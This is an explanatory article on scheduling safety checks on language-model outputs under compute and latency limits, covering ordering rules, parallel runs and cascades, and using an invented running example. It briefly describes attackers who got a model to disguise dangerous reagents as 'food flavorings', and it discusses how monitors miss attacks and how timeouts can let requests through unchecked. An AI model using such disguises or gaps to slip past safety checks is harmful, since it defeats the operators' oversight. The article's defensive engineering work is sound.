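# How to schedule costly safety checks on AI model outputs under delay limits

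## Safety checks, their costs and the scheduling problem

Companies that deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually add separate safety checks. Here, a safety check is any procedure that inspects a model's output, alone or with the prompt, and returns a score or verdict on whether the output is harmful. Some checks take almost no time or computing power, while others take seconds and a sizeable share of the computing power the model uses. Few operators have the time and computing power to run every check on every output, so they need a schedule, which is a rule that sets which checks run on an output, in what order or in parallel, and when checking stops.

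A check that reads a model's answer without the prompt can miss harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes attackers who got a model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings" so that its answer looked innocent by itself. The team replaced separate checks on the prompt and the answer with a single check that reads the answer in the context of the prompt. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then found 0.00885 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, down from 0.01871. Those rates are based on small counts (2 and 13), and the new check needed 50% more compute.

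### The kinds of check, from cheapest to dearest

The cheapest checks are pattern rules, which are lists of forbidden words and regular expressions that match things like card numbers. Amazon Web Services charges nothing for either, while its model-based content filters cost about €0.26 per thousand text units of up to 1,000 characters each (*Amazon Bedrock pricing*). Pattern rules match characters rather than meaning, so a paraphrase gets past them.

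An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations the guarded model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a pass through a separate 4-billion-parameter model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, a 2026 paper on such probes, reports 4 milliseconds for a probe that shares the guarded model's pass and 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate classifiers of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

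Separate classifiers are models that developers have trained on labelled examples to give a verdict directly, and they range widely in size. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared four that needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the compute of the model they guarded. They gave a figure of 0.1% for a probe, which they call illustrative because the true figure depends on confidential details of the model.

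Reasoning reviewers are language models that write out an argument before they give a verdict, often by applying a written policy. Their main advantage is that an operator can change the policy without retraining anything, but they use a lot of compute and add delay. OpenAI reports in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 425 to 792 milliseconds per input for a family of reasoning reviewers, compared with 29 to 74 milliseconds for most of the direct classifiers it tested.

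Human review is the last resort and the slowest check. *ScopeJudge*, a 2026 study of monitors for AI agents that carry out security attacks, treats human attention as something a schedule can use up, because each false alarm sends a legitimate action to a person and enough false alarms cause approval fatigue.

A check that takes more time and compute is not always better. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the largest reviewer that reasons before giving a verdict scored 83.95 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items a check finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A direct classifier half its size scored 84.52 and took 54 milliseconds, compared with the reviewer's 792, although the classifier's score fell to 82.91 when the testers counted its borderline verdicts more strictly. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples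 can still outperform its reasoning models. An operator therefore has to measure how well each check performs before scheduling it.

### What a check costs

A check uses compute, adds delay and blocks some harmless outputs. Anthropic's first-generation system raised compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that these two figures limited its viability. Their production system refuses 0.05% and needs about a fortieth of the compute of their single prompt-and-answer classifier. The drop in refusals is smaller when the system is compared with their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system used 3.5% of that version's compute.

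Two checks use the same amount of compute whether they run in parallel or in sequence, but in parallel the delay is only as long as the slower check. Amazon's service evaluates a prompt against all the configured policies in parallel for this reason, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a probe can run while the model is still generating its output, whereas a separate classifier adds at least one pass of delay. Blocking a finished response also wastes the compute used to generate it, and AWS still charges for that generation.

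Users experience delay as time to first token, the wait until the first word appears, and end-to-end latency, the wait until the whole response has arrived. Gaikwad (2026) notes in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft by an independent researcher, that the two are equal when the service sends the answer in one piece instead of streaming it. A blocking check, which must finish before the output is shown, can therefore increase time to first token by far more than its own running time. If a model generates 20 tokens a second and a 50-millisecond check needs the complete text of a 300-token answer, the reader waits about 15 seconds for the first word instead of a fraction of a second. Customers of the internet company Cloudflare have to choose between blocking and streaming. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, some of its endpoints hold back the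 full response until the check is done, while others stream the text and only log the verdict.

Published delays also depend on which parts of the system are timed. Liu and colleagues timed Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, at 29 milliseconds per input. Cloudflare tells customers to expect the same model to add about 500 milliseconds per request. Hardware and load may explain part of the difference, and so may what each measurement includes. Gaikwad distinguishes the bare model engine from the gateway around it, which adds authentication, queues and filters, and warns against comparing figures across the two. The gateway figure is the right one for planning around a delay limit that users will notice.

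### Coverage, false positives and tail latency

Coverage, or recall, is the share of harmful outputs that the checks catch. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that a check flags. Most checks score each output and flag those above a threshold that the operator picks. A lower threshold raises both coverage and the false positive rate. Operators often fix a tolerable false positive rate and accept the coverage that results. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, a 2026 paper on roadside equipment, reports that a threshold of 0.42, chosen to allow at most 3% false positives, gave 98% coverage with a false positive rate of 2.7%.

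Both rates depend on the outputs being checked as well as on the check itself. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Google's ShieldGemma classifier caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when its threshold allowed 1% false positives on ordinary instructions. When the harmless prompts were instead written to look dangerous, keeping false positives at 1% reduced coverage to between 15% and 31%. *COGNIT-Guard*, a 2026 guardrail paper, reports a similar problem in law, where a model with no training for the task flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions that contained risky keywords. Attackers also change the rates because they keep looking for wording that the check misses, so coverage measured on past attacks may overstate coverage on future ones.

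The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful. It is tiny in most services, which makes small false positive rates look better than they are. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a check with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises about as many false alarms as there are harmful outputs.

Delay should be measured by tail latency as well as the average. Tail latency is the delay that all but the slowest few responses stay within. For example, 95% of responses take no longer than the p95 delay, and 99% take no longer than the p99 delay. One version of the guardrail in *Reflex-Guard*, a 2026 paper on fast prompt screening, had a mean delay of 53 milliseconds and a median of 41, but a p99 of 326. An operator who relied on the mean to promise a delay under 100 milliseconds would exceed that limit on at least one response in a hundred. Developers therefore set targets at percentiles.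 The target for *Persona Guardrail*, a 2026 production system, is less than 100 milliseconds at p90 on each call, though its published measurements leave out network and application overhead.

### Different hazards, or the same hazard twice

Two checks may look for different hazards, for example one for leaked personal data and the other for instructions on making weapons. A safe output has to pass both, so a clean result on one is no reason to skip the other. Most commercial guardrails combine checks in this way. Cloudflare offers thirteen hazard categories plus prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), and lets the customer set each to flag, ignore or block. Amazon went further in June 2026 with an interface that lets developers call supported checks separately (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). Developers can therefore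 choose which checks to run at each step.

False positives add up across hazards. Thirteen checks that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless outputs would together block about 1.3% of them, if their mistakes were independent. A single reviewer also has difficulty getting every verdict right at once. When OpenAI gave its reviewers several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if every label matched, its larger open model scored 46.3% (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025).

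Checks of increasing quality may instead look for the same hazard. For example, a probe, a small classifier and a reasoning reviewer may all estimate whether a response helps someone build a weapon. Each result is evidence about the same question, so a confident result from a check that uses little compute can remove the need for one that uses more. Most of the possible savings come from this case. A real service combines both cases, since it checks for several hazards and has several checks for each serious one.

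### The problem stated formally

Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the coverage of the whole schedule and *f* its false positive rate. Let *H* be the harm from releasing one harmful output, *B* the cost of blocking one harmless output, *c* the average compute per response and *λ* the price of a unit of compute. The operator looks for the schedule that minimises

*p*(1 − *r*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*fB* + *λc*

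subject to a limit *D* on the delay that checking adds. The terms are the expected harm from misses, the expected cost of false blocks, and the compute bill. *H* and *B* are seldom close. In *ScopeJudge* a miss is an attack outside the agent's permitted targets, already carried out, whereas a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time.

Computer scientists call the general version of this problem classification with costly features. A program takes measurements one at a time and decides after each whether to take another or commit to an answer. In *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2019) write the objective as expected classification error plus *λ* times the cost of the measurements. They find *λ* awkward to use because nobody knows in advance how much spending a given value will lead to, so they offer two versions with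 an explicit budget instead.

Under an average budget, mean spending per case must stay below the limit. Janisch and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who can order many tests for a puzzling patient because most patients need few. A hard budget applies to every case, as for a malware scanner that must by contract return an answer within a fixed time. Time saved on one file cannot be used on the next. Janisch and colleagues enforce the hard budget by preventing the program, at each step, from choosing any measurement that would exceed it.

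The operator pays one compute bill for all the traffic, so compute can be budgeted in total. Delay is harder to budget this way, because some responses can be very late even when the average delay is low. The allowed schedules therefore depend on how the operator words the delay limit. Suppose a schedule sends 3% of responses to a reviewer that takes two seconds and adds no delay to the rest. The average added delay is 60 milliseconds. The schedule meets a 500-millisecond limit on added delay at p95, but breaks it at p99 or if the limit applies to every response.

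A hard limit also needs a default verdict for checks that do not finish in time. By default, the software company MuleSoft gives calls to Amazon's guardrail 5,000 milliseconds, then rejects the request. Customers can change the time limit or choose to let the request through unchecked. When no verdict arrives, Cloudflare lets a request through if its categories are only set to flag, but stops it if any is set to block. A slow check can therefore cause a miss or a false block, depending on the default, and the objective above should include both.

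### The running example

The later sections use one example, in which all the numbers are invented. A service produces 1,000,000 responses, of which 1,000 (1 in 1,000) are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. Three checks test for the same hazard. Check P is an activation probe, check S is a small classifier and check L is a reasoning reviewer. S can run at either of two thresholds. At the low threshold, it serves as a screen, which is a first check that uses little compute and sends flagged outputs to a further check instead of blocking them. At the strict threshold, S blocks the outputs it flags.

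| Check | Compute per response (units) | Added delay | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (probe) | 0.01 | none | 95% (950) | 4% (39,960) |
| S, as a screen | 1 | 50 ms | 98% (980) | 20% (199,800) |
| S, strict threshold | 1 | 50 ms | 70% (700) | 0.5% (4,995) |
| L (reasoning reviewer) | 30 | 2,000 ms | 95% (950) | 0.1% (999) |

P and L catch the same number of harmful outputs, but L's extra compute makes it more precise. If each check blocked everything it flagged, P would block about 42 harmless responses for every harmful one, while L would block about one.

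The simplest schedule runs L on every response. It uses 30 units of compute and takes two seconds per response, for a total of 30 million units. It catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 999 harmless ones, which works out to about 31,600 units per catch. If *H* and *B* are measured in the same units, this schedule beats having no checks only if the harm from one harmful release (*H*) exceeds about 31,600 units plus roughly the harm from one false block (*B*). That is easy to argue for a nerve agent recipe but not for mild rudeness. Reviewing harmless responses uses 29.97 million of the 30 million units.

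## Putting checks in order

Suppose a service checks each response for several hazards, one at a time, and the first alarm blocks the response and ends the checking. The order of the checks affects how much time and compute the service uses, but not which responses it blocks, because any single alarm is enough.

This example uses three invented checks, each for a different hazard. Their alarms are independent, so an alarm from one does not change the chance of an alarm from another.

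| Check | Time | Responses flagged | Flagged per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ms | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| B | 50 ms | 1% | 0.02% |
| C | 200 ms | 0.5% | 0.0025% |

A check's alarm rate, the share of responses it flags, includes false alarms. These can far outnumber the correct ones, as they do for check S at its strict threshold. Since a high alarm rate moves a check towards the front of the sequence, a check with many false alarms tends to run early. Whether to keep such a check is a separate decision, but if the operator keeps it, early is the right place for it, because it blocks the same harmless responses in any position.

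### The ratio rule

The best order is from highest to lowest alarm rate per unit of cost. For the three checks above, that means B, then A, then C.

The proof compares two neighbouring checks, 1 and 2. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their alarm rates (the subscripts distinguish them from the base rate *p*), *c*₁ and *c*₂ their costs, and *Q* the probability that a response gets as far as the pair. Check 2 runs only on what check 1 passes, so with check 1 first the pair costs on average

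*Q*[*c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*c*₂]

With check 2 first, the cost is *Q*[*c*₂ + (1 − *p*₂)*c*₁]. Subtracting this from the cost with check 1 first leaves *Q*(*p*₂*c*₁ − *p*₁*c*₂). Check 1 should go first when this difference is negative, which happens exactly when *p*₁/*c*₁ is larger than *p*₂/*c*₂. Swapping the two checks doesn't affect earlier checks. It doesn't affect later ones either, because a response gets past both checks with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) in either order. So whenever a check with a lower ratio comes directly before one with a higher ratio, swapping them lowers the total cost. Repeated swaps sort the checks from highest ratio to lowest, so no other order can have a lower cost.

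The problem comes from factory inspection. According to Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, Price posed it in 1959 for acceptance tests on manufactured items. He solved it by working out the cost of every possible sequence, which is easy for three tests, with 6 possible orders, but ten tests have more than 3.6 million. Mitten proved in 1960 that sorting by the ratio gives the same answer. Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, treat the rule as a special case of a standard method for scheduling jobs on a machine. Ünlüyurt (2004), in *Sequential testing of complex systems*, reviews applications in distributed computing, artificial intelligence, manufacturing and telecommunications.

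Miller extended the rule to tests that a candidate may retake, in a model of US Army basic training that Grieshop's thesis builds on. The ratio becomes the probability of failing every attempt divided by the expected cost of the attempts. The same formula works for a reasoning reviewer whose verdict varies from run to run. If an operator reruns check C after an alarm and blocks only on two alarms in a row, C takes 201 ms on average instead of 200, and the rate of double alarms replaces its alarm rate in the ratio.

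The rule assumes that checks can run in any order, but some have to wait for others. For example, a classifier may need a translation of the response. Ünlüyurt (2025) reports in *Sequential testing problem*, a follow-up to the earlier review, that the problem is NP-complete with arbitrary constraints of this kind, so nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. A service with five or six checks can still compare every permitted order.

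If each check only passes or flags a response, a fixed order works as well as one that adapts to results. The sequence stops at the first flag, so whenever there is another check to choose, all the earlier results are passes. An adaptive order can do better when checks return scores, because a borderline score can guide the choice of the next check.

### Why order saves so little when alarms are rare

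The best order, B, A, C, takes on average

50 + 0.99 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.999 × 200 = 257.7 ms

The worst, C, A, B, takes 259.7 ms. Choosing the right order therefore saves 2 ms, or less than 1%.

Reordering saves little because 98.4% of responses raise no alarm and must pass all three checks, which takes 260 ms in any order. Only the other 1.6% can finish early, so even an order that blocked them instantly would save at most 1.6% of 260 ms, or about 4 ms per response on average. For any set of checks, reordering can save no more than their total time multiplied by the share of responses that raise an alarm. Both p95 and p99 latency are 260 ms in every order, so reordering won't help an operator who is over a percentile limit.

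*Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004), a database paper, reports the same effect in programs that pass a stream of data through several filters and drop an item at the first filter that rejects it. The paper compares two ordering methods on three filters, varying the share of items that each filter let through from 10% to 90%. The choice of method mattered most in the middle of that range. When few items dropped out, the order made little difference to the amount of processing. Even at 90%, each filter rejected a tenth of its items, ten times the alarm rate of check B.

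Order matters when alarms are common. If A, B and C flagged 5%, 50% and 25% of responses, the checks would take an average of 150 ms in the best order and 243 ms in the worst. Rates this high are plausible in a red-teaming exercise, where many responses result from attacks, but unlikely in ordinary traffic.

Saving much time on ordinary traffic requires a way to stop checking early when a response looks safe. Voting is a simple example. Suppose three checks with the times and alarm rates of A, B and C all looked for the same hazard, and the operator blocked a response only if at least two of them flagged it. Once A and B have both passed a response, C cannot change the outcome and does not need to run. If A's and B's alarms were independent or tended to coincide, the two checks would disagree on at most about 1.1% of responses, so checking would take about 62 ms on average instead of 258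 ms. However, the vote releases any harmful response that only one check catches. Voting is also unsuitable when the checks look for different hazards, because a safe response then has to pass every check. Cascades apply the same idea of stopping early to a series of increasingly slow checks, releasing most responses after a fast first check.

### Checks whose alarms overlap

In practice, alarms are rarely independent. A response about mixing household chemicals might set off checks for weapons, drugs and self-harm. The ratio rule can then choose the wrong order, because it uses each check's alarm rate on all responses instead of its rate on the responses that earlier checks let through.

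Babu and colleagues construct a case in which the error is large. All but one of *n* filters are identical and reject the same 51% of items. The remaining filter rejects the other 49%. The ratio rule puts the identical filters first because each has a higher rejection rate. But an item that passes one of them passes them all, so 49% of items go through every filter. The average is 0.49*n* + 0.51 filters per item, or 5.4 for ten filters. Running one of the identical filters and then the remaining filter would take an average of 1.49 filters per item.

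The greedy method avoids this mistake by re-estimating the rates at each step:

1. Put first the check with the highest alarm rate per unit of cost on all responses.
2. Set aside the responses it flags, and measure the remaining checks again on the rest.
3. Put next the check with the highest alarm rate per unit of cost on those, and repeat until every check has a place.

The greedy order is not always the best one. Finding the best order is a problem known as min-sum set cover. Each flagged response is scored by the position of the first check that flags it, and the aim is to minimize the total score. Feige, Lovász and Tetali (2004) proved that the greedy total is at most four times the smallest possible. *Set Covering Problems with General Objective Functions* (2008) adds that they also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP, meaning that every problem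 whose solutions are quick to verify is also quick to solve. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) states that this limit holds even if every response sets off the same number of checks, and *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines* (2026) still gives four as the best possible factor.

Some checks use more resources than others, so ordering them is the problem that *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020) describes as pipelined set cover. Munagala, Babu, Motwani and Widom showed in *The pipelined set cover problem* (2005) that the factor of four still holds, both for the greedy method and for a method that improves an order through small local changes. The factor is smaller for short sequences. Babu and colleagues give 2.35 for 20 filters, and in their experiments the greedy order was usually the best.

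These guarantees matter little in practice for safety checks. The factor of four applies only to the time spent on responses that some check flags. With A, B and C, this is less than 2 ms of the 257.7 ms, and the rest is the same in every order. Four times 2 ms is more than the difference between the best order and the worst.

A fourth invented check, D, shows how the greedy method can help an operator decide whether to keep a check. D takes 50 ms and flags 0.9% of responses, but B also flags nine-tenths of those. The ratio rule puts D second, after B. The greedy method puts it last, because D flags only about 0.09% of the responses that B passes. The two orders take 307.0 and 306.9 ms, a negligible difference. But the re-estimated rate also shows that D adds 50 ms to nearly every response and raises few alarms that B would not. The operator can drop D if most of those extra alarms are false,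 but may want to keep it if they are attacks that nothing else catches.

Checking normally stops at the first alarm, so a sequence doesn't produce all the data needed to re-estimate rejection rates. Babu and colleagues therefore take a random sample of the rejected items and run the remaining filters on them. Ten filters have 5,120 conditional rejection rates, but only 54 are needed to test whether the current order is still greedy. Their program keeps the most recent records and reorders the filters when the rates shift. This approach would also suit a service whose attackers change tactics. The extra runs took 0.9% of processing time with three filters and a 1% sample, and 13% with eight filters and a 5% sample.

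A 1% sample is too small when alarms are rare. At that rate, checks A, B and C would yield about 160 records per million responses, so a window of 1,000 records, the size Babu and colleagues mostly used, would take more than six million responses to fill. The operator can instead run the remaining checks on every blocked response. That raises the average work from 257.7 ms to the full 260 ms but delays nobody, because the service has already blocked the response.

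### Running checks at the same time

Checks that do not need each other's results can run in parallel, so the delay is only as long as the slowest check. Running A, B and C in parallel takes 200 ms and uses 260 ms of work. Compared with the best sequence, this reduces the average delay by 58 ms (22%) and adds 2.3 ms of work (0.9%). The trade-off is favorable because alarms are so rare that a sequence runs nearly every check on nearly every response anyway.

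The service can avoid most of the extra work by cancelling the remaining checks as soon as one raises an alarm. The table compares four plans, two of which run all the checks at the same time.

| Plan | Average delay | Delay if no check flags | Average work |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A, then C | 257.7 ms | 260 ms | 257.7 ms |
| A and B together, then C | 247.8 ms | 250 ms | 257.8 ms |
| All together, no cancelling | 200 ms | 200 ms | 260 ms |
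| All together, cancelling at the first alarm | 198.3 ms | 200 ms | 258.3 ms |

An operator who cancels checks loses the records of overlapping alarms that a full parallel run produces automatically. Those records may be worth 1.7 ms of work per response to an operator who is still deciding which checks to keep.

These figures assume that each check has its own hardware. On a single shared processor, 260 ms of work takes 260 ms however the operator arranges it. Watt, in *An Analytic Model for Colluding Processes*, shows that running tasks side by side can be faster than running them in any sequence, even on one processor, if their running times are unpredictable and any one success finishes the job. An alarm counts as a success, so the result applies to responses that some check flags. A harmless response gains nothing because it has to wait for all the checks.

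Real checks also vary in speed from one response to the next. If each of three checks independently exceeds its own p99 delay on 1% of responses, about 3% of responses will wait for at least one slow check. To keep 99% of responses within a limit, each check must meet that limit on about 99.7% of them. An operator who looks only at each check's p99 delay will underestimate the group's p99 delay.

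Plans that run some checks first and the rest together lie between the two extremes. The one in the table is a poor choice because it saves only 2.2 ms of work compared with the full parallel run and delays the average response by another 48 ms. A mixed plan works better when the first check takes very little time. Suppose comparing a response against a list of forbidden patterns takes 1 ms, and this check flags 2% of responses. Running it before the other three delays a harmless response by 1 ms and saves 5.2 ms of work on average, because the other three never start on the responses it flags.

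Researchers have studied mixed plans as testing in batches. In the standard model that Ünlüyurt describes, each batch has a fixed cost in addition to the cost of its tests. For safety checks, the fixed cost might be the network trip to an outside service. The higher it is, the stronger the case for a few large batches. For independent tests that all have to pass, Ünlüyurt reports methods that come as close to the best plan as the user likes. There are only 13 possible plans for three checks, so an operator with a short list can work out the cost of each. Ünlüyurt also notes that studies using real data are rare, so the theory is a better guide to which plan is best on paper than to how much a working service would save.

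The order of the checks affects how many responses a service can handle per second, much as it affects delay. If one copy of check C handles one response at a time, it can process five per second. Placing it after A and B lets the service accept 5.06 responses per second, because A and B block 1.1% of them before they reach C. *Query Optimization over Web Services*, by Srivastava, Munagala and colleagues, gives an algorithm for arranging calls to several web services so that they run in parallel and the total running time is as short as possible. For safety checks with rare alarms, though, the operator would gain far more from adding a second copy of C than from reordering the checks.

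Amazon's guardrail service runs its policies in parallel, but developers who call its checks separately can build a mixed plan around their own pattern rules. They then have to measure alarm rates and overlaps themselves, and on ordinary traffic they should expect to save little work unless the first check takes very little compute and is fairly likely to raise an alarm.

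## Cascades: a cheap check first, an expensive one when needed

A cascade runs a cheap check on every response and a more expensive one only on the responses that the cheap check flags. Most harmless responses leave after the first check, so the service saves compute on ordinary traffic, where reordering saves almost nothing. With two checks for the same hazard, a cascade works like this:

1. The first check, the screen, scores every response.
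2. If the score is at or below the screen's threshold, the service releases the response and stops checking.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the service escalates the response by running the second check on it.
4. The service blocks the response if the second check flags it too, and otherwise releases it.

A cascade blocks a response only if both checks flag it, unlike a sequence of checks for different hazards. Adding a stage therefore removes false alarms but adds misses.

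### Cost and coverage

Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the compute costs of the two checks. In this section, *f* is the share of responses that the screen escalates, not the false positive rate. The average cost per response is

*c*₁ + *f* *c*₂

The cascade uses less compute than running the second check on everything whenever *f* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂. Check S takes a thirtieth as much compute as check L, so screening with S would save compute even if it escalated 96% of responses to L.

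Let *r*₁ be the share of harmful outputs that the screen flags, and *r*₂ the share of those escalated outputs that the second check also flags. The coverage of the cascade is

*r* = *r*₁*r*₂

A false alarm from the screen only triggers one run of the second check, which will probably clear the response. But if the screen misses a harmful output, that output is released without further checks, so coverage can never exceed *r*₁, however good the second check is. Operators should therefore give a screen a much lower threshold than they would for a check that blocks responses. Check P is a good screen, even though its 42 false alarms per catch would make it a terrible check for blocking.

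### The running example as a cascade

With P as the screen and L as the second check, P escalates 950 harmful and 39,960 harmless responses, together 4.09% of the million. The checks use an average of 0.01 + 0.0409 × 30 = 1.24 units per response, compared with 30 for L alone. If P and L make their mistakes independently within each class (harmful and harmless), L flags 95% of the harmful responses that P escalates, so coverage is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. L also flags 0.1% of the 39,960 harmless ones, so the service wrongly blocks about 40 responses, compared with 999 for L alone.

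About 97% of this compute goes to reviewing P's false alarms. Halving P's false positive rate would nearly halve the total compute, while eliminating P's own compute would save less than 1%.

Adding S as a screen between P and L reduces compute again, to 0.32 units per response. Of the responses S receives from P, it sends L 931 of the 950 harmful ones and 7,992 of the 39,960 harmless ones, so L reads only 0.89% of all traffic. Coverage is 88.4%.

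The table lists four schedules from least to most compute, assuming mistakes are independent. The last column shows the additional compute per additional catch, relative to the schedule above or, for the first schedule, to no checks.

| Schedule | Compute per response | Share that L reads | Coverage | Harmless responses blocked | Compute per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, then S, then L | 0.32 | 0.89% | 88.4% | 8 | 360 |
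| P, then L | 1.24 | 4.09% | 90.25% | 40 | 51,000 |
| S, then L | 7.02 | 20.08% | 93.1% | 200 | 203,000 |
| L alone | 30 | 100% | 95% | 999 | 1,209,000 |

L uses about 31,600 units per catch on average, but the final 19 catches take about 1.2 million units each. Leaving aside the effect of wrong blocks, an operator willing to spend 100,000 units to prevent one harmful release should choose P followed by L from this list.

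If the mistakes are not independent, coverage for P followed by L depends on how much they overlap. It is 90% when the two checks miss entirely different harmful responses, and rises to 95% when they miss the same 50.

Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. If P flags every harmless response that L flags, the cascade wrongly blocks 999 responses, as many as L alone. A reviewer may well flag the same harmless chemistry lesson that a probe flags, so the true number of wrongly blocked responses is probably above 40.

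Overlap also affects how much S saves. The estimate of 0.32 units assumes that S clears 80% of P's false alarms, the same share as for all harmless responses. If S flagged all of P's false alarms, the three-stage cascade would use 1.28 units, slightly more than P followed by L, and would catch fewer harmful responses. An operator should therefore measure S on the responses that P escalates before adding it to the cascade.

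### From face detection to spam filters

Cascades became well known through face detection. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, searched pictures for faces by testing millions of small windows. Almost no window contains a face, much as almost no response is harmful. Their first stage made two brightness comparisons, such as whether the eye region is darker than the cheeks. It took about 60 processor instructions, kept every face in the validation set and rejected 60% of the other windows. The full detector had 38 stages and more than 6,000 comparisons, but on a test set of 75 million windows it made an average of only 10 per window.

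In a longer account of the work, Viola and Jones explain why the stages can be so crude. Ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces reaching them keep about 90% overall. Each stage can let through 30% of the non-faces it receives, because only about 6 in a million will pass all ten. A stage in a long cascade therefore needs a very high detection rate but can have a moderate false positive rate. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* points out that machine learning algorithms aren't usually designed for extremely high detection rates, so standard training doesn't produce this balance by itself.

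Each percentage in this calculation is a share of the windows that reach that stage, not of all windows. Early stages remove the easy non-faces, so later stages get harder cases and raise more false alarms at the same coverage. Viola and Jones trained each stage on the false alarms of the stages before it. In a small test, a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers was about as accurate as a single 200-feature classifier and almost ten times faster.

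Their method also includes a simple procedure for setting thresholds. The designer chooses the lowest acceptable coverage and the highest acceptable false positive rate for each stage. After training a stage, the designer lowers its threshold until the cascade built so far reaches the coverage target on validation data, then adds features if there are too many false positives. The designer keeps adding stages until the overall false positive rate is low enough. Viola and Jones would have preferred to choose the number of stages, their sizes and their thresholds together, but called that "a tremendously difficult problem".

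For a safety cascade, the hard part is finding enough harmful examples. Even if a stage flags all 300 harmful outputs in a test, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. If one in a thousand outputs is harmful, collecting 300 harmful ones by random sampling means labelling about 300,000 outputs.

A decade later, Chen, Xu and colleagues trained all the stages together in *Classifier Cascade for Minimizing Feature Evaluation Cost* (2012). Their example is an email filter that must average less than 10 milliseconds per message. It can spend 30 milliseconds reading the text in an occasional image if it can reject most spam by the sender's address in under one millisecond. The training objective adds the prediction error to the computation each stage requires, weighted by the share of inputs expected to reach that stage. Because a hard threshold makes this objective change abruptly,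 they replaced it with a steep but smooth curve during training. They then adjusted one stage at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeated the cycle until the objective stopped improving.

Joint training can move a computationally heavy measurement to an early stage if it rejects enough inputs to save more computation than it uses. The algorithm also counts each measurement only once, because later stages can reuse the result. On web-search ranking data, Chen and colleagues report cutting average computation to about a tenth of the original with a marginal loss of precision. An operator who buys a reviewer model from another company can't retrain it this way, but can still choose all the thresholds together by measuring the whole cascade.

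### One threshold or two

The cascades above use one threshold on the screen's score. They release outputs that score below it and escalate the rest to the second check. A two-threshold cascade also blocks the highest-scoring outputs immediately, so the second check reads only the outputs with scores in the middle.

To illustrate the difference, suppose check S runs first on all responses, blocks those above the stricter of its two thresholds, and sends those between the thresholds to L. Coverage rises from 93.1% to 96.6%, because S blocks 35 harmful responses that L would have cleared. Resource use falls slightly, from 7.02 to 6.85 units. But S also blocks 4,995 harmless responses, and L would have cleared all but about five of them, so there are about 143 additional false blocks for each additional harmful response caught.

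The trade is far better when P runs first, because P clears 96% of the harmless responses and S then wrongly blocks only about 200. If all three checks make independent mistakes, the cascade catches 91.8% of harmful responses, blocks about 208 harmless ones and uses 0.29 units of compute. It catches more harmful responses than P followed by L, with less than a quarter of the compute. The upper threshold is therefore most useful after an earlier stage has removed most of the harmless traffic, and it has to be extremely strict if used in a first stage.

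A common way to set the thresholds is to escalate whenever the first model is unsure. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) defines confidence as the probability a model gives its most likely answer, and accepts the answer of the first model in the cascade whose confidence is high enough. This rule needs no retraining and often does as well as more complex methods, though the paper notes that the reasons were poorly understood.

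Escalating an output is worthwhile if the second check reduces the expected harm from errors by more than it costs to run. The first check's confidence measures only how likely that check is to be wrong. Confidence ranks outputs correctly for escalation if the second check is about equally reliable on all of them, because the outputs with the lowest confidence then benefit most.

Ranking outputs by the first check's confidence can go wrong when the same outputs are hard for both checks. Suppose the first check is wrong on 45% of one group of outputs and the second on 40%, perhaps because the policy itself is vague. On another group, the first check is wrong 10% of the time and the second 1%. Escalation removes 5 errors per hundred outputs in the first group and 9 in the second, but a confidence rule escalates the first group before the second. The rule also fails when the first check is wrong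 but highly confident, as it may be on traffic unlike its training data.

Using the same confidence threshold to release and to block outputs also causes a problem when harm is rare and missing it has serious consequences. A 90% threshold releases any output with up to a 10% chance of being harmful, which is up to 100 times the base rate in the running example. Operators need to set the two thresholds separately, because one controls how many harmful outputs are released and the other how many harmless ones are blocked.

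### Google DeepMind's probe study

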